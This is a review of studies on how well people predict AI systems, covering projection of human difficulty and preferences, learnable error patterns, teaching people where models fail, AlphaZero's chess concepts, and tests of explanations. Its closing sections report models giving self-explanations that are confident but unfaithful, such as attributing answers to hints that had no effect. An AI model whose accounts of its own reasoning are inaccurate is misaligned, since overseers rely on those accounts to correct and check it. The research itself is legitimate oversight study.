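| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models tested for users who can tolerate mistakes and the worst for users who can't. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. A larger model gets more answers right, and people who see a right answer raise their expectations for related questions, including some that the model gets wrong. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 (70B) correctly followed a series of position swaps in a football team but failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the first answer became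 more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by 0.013, so people would be only one or two percentage points more confident about GPT-4's mistakes. The beliefs here are BERT's estimates of what people would think, and nobody in the survey judged GPT-4 by name. The rescaling also removes the effect of how many mistakes a model makes, so GPT-4 might still do less harm in total. The result is better read as a warning that people don't automatically doubt a stronger model on the questions it gets wrong.

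### Expecting an AI to share human preferences

Some decisions have no correct answer, such as how much money to give away, so predicting an AI's decision depends on knowing which options it tends to choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied such predictions with 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants first made nine decisions with small sums at stake. Then they read the instructions the researchers had given an AI chatbot and predicted the average choice it made for a user. They earned a bonus for coming within 10% of GPT-4o's average, although they didn't know which model it was.

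The researchers measured projection with an index for each decision:

index = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is people's average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice, and X is people's own average choice. An index of 1 means people predicted the AI's average choice exactly. An index of 0 means they predicted their own average choice, which is complete projection. At 0.5, the prediction is equally far from both averages.

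| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| How many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| What number to pick when the winner is closest to two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

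Across all nine decisions, the index was between 0.08 and 0.20. Even these low values can overstate how accurate the predictions were, because the index doesn't account for direction. In the betting task, people expected the AI to take slightly more risk than they themselves took, but it took much less.

He and colleagues also found that people project their individual tastes onto the AI. For every 10 extra tokens a participant gave to the stranger, they predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People's generosity also predicted what they expected in a version of the giving task that they hadn't done themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Frequent AI users projected about as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

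In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate because people are more like each other than like GPT-4o. On average, they expected people to give away 24 tokens, and the true figure was 20. The first group's predictions about GPT-4o had been off by 17 tokens.

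How poorly people predict an AI's choices depends on the model. Their predictions were closer to the choices of two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in a few cases were closer to an AI's choices than to people's own. A later model might match the predictions even better, but projecting personal tastes would still cause errors, because a generous person and a selfish person who each expect the same AI to choose as they would can't both be right.

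He and colleagues also prove that making an AI's choices closer to human ones can leave some users worse off. Suppose a busy user loses 1 point by making a rough choice alone, or the square of the AI's bias by letting the AI choose. If the user notices only half of any bias, the apparent loss from using an AI with a bias of 2.2 is 1.1² = 1.21 points, so the user sensibly refuses to use it. When the developer reduces the bias to 1.8, the apparent loss falls to 0.9² = 0.81 points, so the user lets the AI choose and actually loses 1.8² = 3.24 points.

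### An experiment in which easy mistakes mattered little

If people assume that AI systems find the same tasks hard as humans do, an AI that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026). Participants first saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The researchers planted these errors, so the results don't depend on any particular model.

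Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

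Projection did show up in what people believed, so this result doesn't simply contradict the earlier experiments. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI more than the others did. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about $0.05 in bids, so it could have missed a smaller one. The effect of failures had also been small in the maths experiment. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams did bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. This comes only from an exploratory analysis, but it may mean that people who follow AI have learned to expect strange mistakes.

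As another explanation, Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may care less about whether a tool's limits match their expectations than about whether those limits are clear. The errors in this study fell at one end of a visible scale, which made the pattern easy to notice. A participant who had worked out that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and averaging the bids would hide that change. The experiment doesn't establish that participants reasoned this way. The delegation experiment with Morgan gives some reason to doubt it, since a third of those participants missed a colour-coded pattern after 60 problems.

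### Do newer models fail where people fail?

ChatGPT's errors in 2023 were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. Expecting an AI system to struggle where people do would be more accurate today if newer models failed on the questions people find hard, but nobody seems to have put the same maths questions to a current model. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, June 2026) is the closest test. It reports results on 339 maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, each with the official error rate from a national cohort of candidates.

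This error rate accounted for 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned at length first. The figure for ChatGPT in 2023 was 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the exams differ and averaging over many models smooths out each model's quirks. Still, how hard a question was for people helped predict how often these models got it wrong, though it left most of the variation unexplained.

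How hard people found a question predicted some models' failures better than others'. Park and colleagues found pairs of models with almost the same score where one failed mainly on questions that were hard for people and the other often failed on easy ones. Longer reasoning sometimes turned a right answer to an easier question into a wrong one. With long reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.6%, GPT-5.1 93.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore got only about two questions wrong, too few to show a pattern.

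In some areas, people and models do struggle with the same kinds of question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, from June 2026, compares 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. It reports that people got 71% right and that their accuracy on different categories of question correlated at 0.89 with that of one model, gemma-4-12b. The link between human and model errors was broadly consistent across the other models.

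In other studies, stronger models succeed where people fail. *The Shared Word* (November 2026) reports that models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that people solved more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the human judges had solved, and the researchers couldn't find a single reason why. Similarly, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (October 2025) reports that larger models differed more from people on some confusing sentence structures because they understood them better. An overseer who assumes that models struggle where people do will underrate such models on hard tasks, which wastes their abilities but is not usually dangerous.

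Projection works less well for marking pupils' short answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (March 2026), a review that pools results from many studies, finds no reliable link between the questions on which human markers disagree and those on which language models mark badly. Some answers that people mark consistently are hard for models, which can have trouble with children's spelling. In language learning, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (October 2026) reports that people and models generalise in quite different ways from the form of an expression alone.

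Newer models don't always follow human difficulty more closely than older ones. An overseer also can't solve this problem by asking a model which questions people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025) found that larger models' difficulty estimates tend to agree with one another but systematically differ from students' actual results.

### When projection is a sensible default

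Dreyfuss and Raux choose not to call projection a bias. A new user knows a great deal about people and almost nothing about an AI system, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. A user who instead learned about each task separately would avoid the errors that projection causes, but would need many more observations. The better approach depends on how closely the AI's errors follow human difficulty in the task at hand.

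The risk of projection also depends on how the overseer uses the prediction. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and the overseer has time to check 20. If errors are equally common at every level of difficulty, checking the 20 hardest will find about six, the same as checking at random. If errors are more common on hard questions, it will find more. Checking the hardest questions first is therefore sensible unless the AI fails mostly on easy ones. But it is dangerous to treat the other 80 answers as safe because they are easier, since about 24 of them are wrong if errors are equally common at every level.

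Projection is most misleading when an overseer takes success on hard tasks as proof of reliability on easy ones, especially where one mistake could do serious harm. It is also a poor guide to an AI's preferences if GPT-4o is typical. It may work better for broader traits. In October 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training one trait would affect others nearly as well by assuming human psychology (a correlation of 0.32) as by the best methods tried (0.34 to 0.35), though no method did very well.

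When an AI system relies on a shortcut, the cause of its failure may be something that doesn't make the task harder for people. Red tape doesn't make a soft toy any harder for a person to recognise, so projection would give Ines no reason to check parcels with red tape. After seeing the mistake, she might conclude that the system is bad at recognising toys, or bad at its job in general, and both conclusions would lead her to check the wrong parcels. The third premise holds for some tasks and some models, but an overseer can't tell which ones without testing the system. However, a system doesn't have to resemble people to be predictable. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are nothing like people, yet everybody knows what to expect from them.

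## Which hidden rules people can learn by watching or being taught

People can easily predict calculators, so how hard a system is to predict must depend partly on the rule it follows. Researchers can study this by building systems with known rules, letting people watch the systems, and checking what people work out.

### Guessing how an algorithm ranks posts

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people in the United States to work out how an algorithm had ranked a feed of political posts. They built 25 algorithms and assigned each participant one, so about 50 people studied each. Each post came from Twitter/X and included its text, date, and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

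Participants first studied the feed for at least a minute. It began with six posts from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and they could add more. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts. For each pair, they chose the post they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and found out whether they were right. The test was another 30 pairs without feedback, and guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, participants described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

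Before running the experiment, the researchers registered their prediction that people would do best when the concept behind a rule met three conditions: it came readily to mind ("available"), it was one idea rather than a mixture of several ("compact"), and the person and the algorithm applied it in the same way ("aligned"). The amount of computing a rule needs is not one of the conditions.

| What the algorithm put at the top | How it worked this out | Which condition it fails |
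|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | By reading the number | None |
| The most toxic posts | With a neural network used in content moderation | None |
| The best-written posts | With ratings from the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Posts whose punctuation has the highest share of commas | By counting | Comes readily to mind |
| Posts that say most about time | With ratings from GPT-4o | Comes readily to mind |
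| Posts with the highest value of (likes − 20 × retweets) / views | By arithmetic | Forms one idea |
| The most caring posts | With a language model that is only moderately good at this | Applied as people apply it |

Participants were right 85% of the time on the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time on the other 20. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% on each of the five and at most 61.6% on each of the others. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no statistically significant difference.

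Popowski and colleagues conclude that a complex algorithm can be easy to predict. Nobody can follow the billions of numbers inside GPT-4o, but people can predict which of two posts it will rate as better written because its ratings tend to match their own idea of good writing. An algorithm that counted commas was far simpler, yet only a few people noticed what it was doing.

The 85% comes from a favourable setup. Every test pair set a post from the top of the ranking against one from the bottom, so the two were always far apart. The researchers had also told participants that the text, the date and the engagement numbers could matter, and that the colour of the profile picture could not. The condition that people apply a concept the same way the algorithm does nearly restates the result, because people who meet it will predict the algorithm once they know its rule. Some of the algorithms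 failed this condition because the researchers had added random noise to them, which also lowers the best score anyone could get.

None of this explains why people missed the comma rule, which was simple and consistent and used only information they could see. Across the whole study, people whose description matched the real rule completely were right on 97.5% of pairs, so applying a rule was easy for those who had thought of it. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched completely or strongly, and 125 of them were studying one of the five predictable algorithms. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement numbers, 44% believed it used them.

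The maze studies pointed to the same weakness, since observers could infer the oversight only after considering it as a possibility. The tape rule at Ines's depot is as simple, visible and easy to miss as the comma rule.

### Right predictions from wrong theories

About 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time, although their description of the algorithm had little or nothing in common with how it worked. About one in 1,250 people would score that high on 30 pairs by guessing, so most of these participants had learned something real.

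Some participants had found features that happened to correlate with the real rule. One, whose algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views, put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, placed posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower and predicted the order almost perfectly. A post's pronouns don't determine its age, so this correlation must have been a coincidence in the posts the study used.

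Popowski and colleagues measured how often two rules would put a pair of posts in the same order. For the pairs in the likes condition, ranking by replies, retweets or views always gave the same order as ranking by likes, so the test could not distinguish participants who knew the rule from those who thought the algorithm counted replies. For the pairs in the writing-quality condition, ranking the least toxic posts first gave the same order as ranking by writing quality 85% of the time. A participant who believed that the algorithm rewarded politeness could have scored 85%, which is the average score for the five predictable algorithms. Complete descriptions of the rule were rarer in this condition than in the other four.

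Practice doesn't reliably expose a wrong theory of this kind. If a theory gives the right order for 87% of pairs, about 25% of the people who hold it will see no mistakes in ten practice questions (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Most of the others will see only one or two, which they can easily put down to noise.

People who did notice mistakes often added to their theory rather than replacing it. More than 50 participants described adding features after practice questions contradicted a simpler idea. One came to believe that the algorithm had something to do with views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a theory doesn't specify how the features combine, so some combination will fit almost any ranking. This makes the theory hard to disprove and of little use for predicting the next ranking.

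A wrong theory's accuracy is the share of cases in which it happens to agree with the real rule, and this share can change even if the algorithm doesn't. Suppose a moderator thinks that the writing-quality algorithm rewards politeness, and predicts 85% of pairs correctly. An organised campaign then posts so much well-written abuse that half of all pairs now consist of a well-written insult and a clumsy but civil post. The moderator gets all of those pairs wrong. If the moderator still gets 85% of the other half right, overall accuracy falls to about 43%, which is worse than guessing. Someone who knew the real rule would predict the new pairs as well as the old ones.

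This matters most when the system relies on a shortcut. Ines's belief that her system recognised glassware was a wrong theory of this kind, and her theory failed on exactly the parcels the system got wrong. A better test of such a theory would use cases where it and other plausible theories predict different results, just as a teacher chooses a subtraction sum on which two faults give different answers.

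### Errors that people can learn to expect

Popowski and colleagues point out that their three conditions may not be enough for predicting a system's errors, because a person may also need to know what the system does when it fails at its aim. Researchers who study human-AI teams use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In experiments from 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether objects were defective, using recommendations from an AI that they could accept or override. Mistakes carried a high penalty, so participants had a reason to learn when the AI was wrong.

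Two equally accurate systems can differ in how easily people learn their error boundaries. Suppose a tenth of a company's invoices are handwritten. One system misreads all the handwritten invoices and no others, while another misreads a tenth of all invoices at random. A clerk can learn to check only the handwritten invoices when using the first system, but with the second has no pattern to learn and has to check everything, like the participants whose writing assistant made random spelling mistakes.

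Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 people work with one such system, Whisper, which translated French speech into English text. For each of 16 passages, participants could hear the French, read the English, and see a question about the passage. They then chose which sentences, if any, to send to a "professional translator", and a second AI system answered the question using the resulting text.

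The second system always answered correctly when given a perfect translation, but it got 11 of the 16 questions wrong when given Whisper's. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, minus a share for every sentence they had sent for retranslation, and lost six points if they missed the sentence that caused a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to send only the one sentence that mattered for the answer.

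On average, participants got better at this over the 16 passages. The 14 fluent in French and the 18 with intermediate French improved, but the 13 with only basic French fell further behind the best possible score. They tended to avoid the penalty by sending more sentences for retranslation, which people can do without learning anything about when the system fails.

How well participants learned also depended on the kind of error. They learned fastest about translations that were incomplete or sounded unnatural, and about errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They had the most trouble with the difference between topics. Whisper did worse on sports than on science. Participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other, but they lost the most points on these errors and hardly improved. The ranking of error types is uncertain because there were only 16 passages, but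 it fits the feed experiment. People noticed faults that showed in the text, and mostly missed a pattern in what the text was about. Shortcuts can be even harder to notice, because the label "fragile" looks the same whether it is wrongly applied to a soft toy or correctly applied to a wine glass.

Han and colleagues also highlighted likely errors for one group of participants. In that group, the second system answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 65% in the group without help. But the group with highlights scored fewer points on average (39, compared with 47) because people often sent whatever was highlighted for retranslation. They caught more errors by relying on the highlights, with little sign that they understood the translation system any better. Each group had only 15 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

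### Teaching people where a model fails

If people don't think of a pattern themselves, somebody who has found it could tell them. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and exam questions from a standard benchmark, MMLU. An automatic method grouped the model's answers and described where it did well or badly, and people learned these descriptions before answering questions with the model's help. Learning them didn't make people's answers more accurate. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why.

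One possibility was that there was no pattern to teach. To check, they defined two measures for any group of questions, such as those on one school subject:

- coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group with low coverage isn't worth remembering, and people have little reason to avoid using the model on a group with a low error ratio. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the model gets at least one question in three wrong. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, five skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for GPT-4o, a stronger model, and accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Overseers may therefore learn less from lists of weak subjects when models are stronger, although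 two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Researchers can also group errors in other ways, and a shortcut needn't follow the boundaries of school subjects.

The descriptions may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover weak subjects and skills that the researchers had already identified, and had a language model rate each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Simply asking GPT-4o what the wrong answers had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to 4.47.

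The measure of success was also a problem. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help, which depends on what people know as well as on whether they understand the model. Suppose the model gets 16 of 40 law questions right, and a user working alone would get 12. A user who learns that the model is bad at law and stops using it for law will drop from 16 right answers to 12, even though the lesson worked. That knowledge would still help an overseer who could pass the law questions to a lawyer.

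Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Participants did not have to answer the questions themselves, and they could say they were uncertain. They took this test before and after a lesson that used the same descriptions as in 2023. Of the 20, 18 did better afterwards, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it.

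The study shows that people can learn and apply such descriptions, but it probably overstates how much better they became at foreseeing the model's mistakes. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group without the lesson. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a pilot with online workers had produced mostly unusable answers. They also marked participants on whether they chose the option the lesson implied. For questions that matched none of the descriptions, participants had to recognise that no description applied. Scores on those questions rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have matched questions to descriptions before the lesson.

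Some participants also applied the descriptions too widely. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants had been taught that the model did well on sociology, and Stringham and colleagues suggest that people counted moral scenarios as sociology. Before the lesson, participants expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only three. People who are told a pattern again have to rely on their own sense of which questions belong together to decide which cases it covers.

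Even a perfect lesson of this kind teaches people only where a model tends to fail, as when Ines discovered that her system made mistakes on Mondays. A lesson about the tape would stay useful for longer, but somebody would first have to discover the tape.

### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The rule may also be one that nobody has thought of. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

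The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations of the game. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at one step of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ its activity at the same step of a worse one. The researchers searched for a direction v that made v · z⁺ higher than v · z⁻ at every step while using as little of the network as possible. Such a direction captures something the preferred continuation has more of.

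Most of the concepts that Schut and colleagues found were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, they took, for each concept, an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the network's activity during human games could account for them just as well as its activity during AlphaZero's own games.

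Each grandmaster studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave the grandmasters no names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | New puzzles solved afterwards |
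|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where an enemy pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves the enemy king less well protected, though the bishop's detour looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. This gives AlphaZero the better position, but AlphaZero would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square. Human players learn not to give up their queen for less, so they are unlikely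 to consider a plan that depends on doing so.

Concepts like this may be common in strong chess programs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

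The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. No comparison group solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. They describe the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters also differ greatly from most overseers, who are not among the best in the world at the task they supervise.

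If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without being able to name them. Even the researchers say that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. An overseer could still use such a skill to predict a system's choices, but would find it hard to explain the skill to a colleague or check it for mistakes. The concepts in this study were also strengths, so the researchers could take both the lessons and the answers from AlphaZero's best play and generate as many examples as they needed. A lesson about a shortcut needs examples in which the system goes wrong, and an overseer may not have any before the first failure.

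## Whether explanations help people predict a model

An overseer who hasn't thought of a system's rule might learn it from an explanation. An explanation that mentioned the tape would have given Ines the idea she lacked. Language models will write an explanation for any answer, and researchers can compute explanations for other systems, for example by highlighting the parts of an input that most affected the output. But an explanation can be convincing without being accurate, so researchers often judge explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the system does.

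### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers measure this twice and take the difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Without the subtraction, the explanation would get credit for everything the observer already knew. The result also depends on whether the observer predicts the model's output for the same input or a changed one.

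Suppose Ines's system starts printing a reason with each label, and the reason is always the colour of the tape. In a test on the same inputs, she predicts the labels of 20 ordinary parcels, reads the reasons, and predicts again. She gets all 20 right both times, so the reasons don't improve her score, even though they are true. An explanation can also score well on this kind of test by giving away the answer. "This box contains glass" would help anyone guess the label "fragile", whatever the system had based the label on.

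In a test on changed inputs, the testers swap the red and brown tape on the same 20 parcels. Ines sees each original parcel with its label and predicts the label after the swap. She gets all 20 wrong without the printed reasons, because she expects no label to change, and all 20 right with them, a gain of 100 percentage points. If the system had printed the size of the box as its reason, she would still have got all 20 wrong. This test can therefore distinguish a true explanation from a plausible false one, but only if the testers change a feature that affects the label. If they had changed the colour of the boxes instead, she would have got all 20 right with or without an explanation.

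Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people both kinds of test with five types of computed explanation. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people the workings of a simple model that estimated flat prices. This helped people predict the model's estimates but made them worse at noticing its large errors.

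Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied the case closest to Ines's. They trained image models to rely on planted cues, such as a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already suspect it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see. Some explanation methods also pointed to a planted cue in models that didn't use it.

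### What people gain from a model's own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in words, which might be more useful than highlighting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and the answer from GPT-4, which was presented as a "robot". They then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and later with it. The related questions were produced in seven ways.

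| How the researchers changed the question | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Added context (the pet in question is a large wild tiger) | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a word (a car becomes a sports car) | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity (all birds become some birds) | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write a new question | 56% | 54% |
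| Had GPT-4 write a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Had Llama 3.3 write a new question | 58% | 58% |
| *All questions* | *61.4%* | *63.4%* |

In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy rose by two percentage points overall with explanations, a gain that could easily be chance, and it didn't improve at all for two of the seven types. Their conclusion that explanations consistently help both people and language models is therefore too strong for people. People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may have come from seeing each question a second time.

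The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils, and the new question was about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people didn't know what to expect. Sometimes a vivid but irrelevant detail led volunteers to change a correct guess to a wrong one. For instance, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

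Explanations may work better for some tasks than for others. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, studied news summaries and medical advice, for which a model can give many acceptable outputs. GPT-4 Turbo explained what its output should contain, and the researchers then gave it new inputs to which every point of the explanation applied. Six students checked how many of those points turned up in the new output:

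precision = points of the explanation that appear in the new output / all points in the explanation

Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice depends more on details than summaries do. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

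The study had no comparison without explanations, so neither figure measures a simulatability gain. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the main event, so the explanations for summaries may have added very little. The students also checked outputs rather than predicting them. The medical figure is also uncertain because a language model split the explanations into points, and the students judged that it had split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly.

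### When the predictor is another model

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most recent studies use language models as the predictors. Hong and Roth also gave their test to two language models. On average, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison is rough, because the models could decline to guess and people saw only GPT-4's explanations. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. So a gain for a language model is weak evidence that people would gain too.

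Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement of a case that differed in only one or two features, such as the patient's age. The researchers took these cases from real datasets so that the combinations of features would be realistic.

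Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. When accuracy is already high, it has little room to rise, so Mayne and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The gains from the models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%.

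Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

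Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied less orderly behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their AI agent searched responses to mostly real user prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The line used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 attempts.

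Karvonen and colleagues then asked two other models to explain similar behaviour of their own, and tested whether the explanations helped five language models predict the effects of such edits. The original explanations didn't help. The researchers next used the results of thousands of these investigations to train the two models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strongest predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so believing the explanations could reduce their accuracy more.

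A simpler test shows what went wrong with Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models. Karvonen and colleagues added hints, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, to exam questions and asked the models to explain their answers.

| Model | Blamed the hint when it had changed the answer | Blamed the hint when it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59% | 58% |
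| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 70% | 29% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to hints regardless of whether the hints had affected them. The larger model's explanations became more informative, but they still missed three in ten of the hints that had changed an answer. To find a shortcut, an overseer needs explanations that mention a cue if and only if it affected the answer.

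The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differ, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's record contains about ten features, so an explanation has a fair chance of mentioning the right one. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause. The conversation task is closer to the overseer's situation, because the behaviour was unexpected and nobody had listed the possible causes in advance.

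Researchers also disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that a model can draw on information that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical data about one of them, and the model described in the data predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The tests measure different things, so both results could be right, but they give an overseer little reason to treat a model as an authority on itself.

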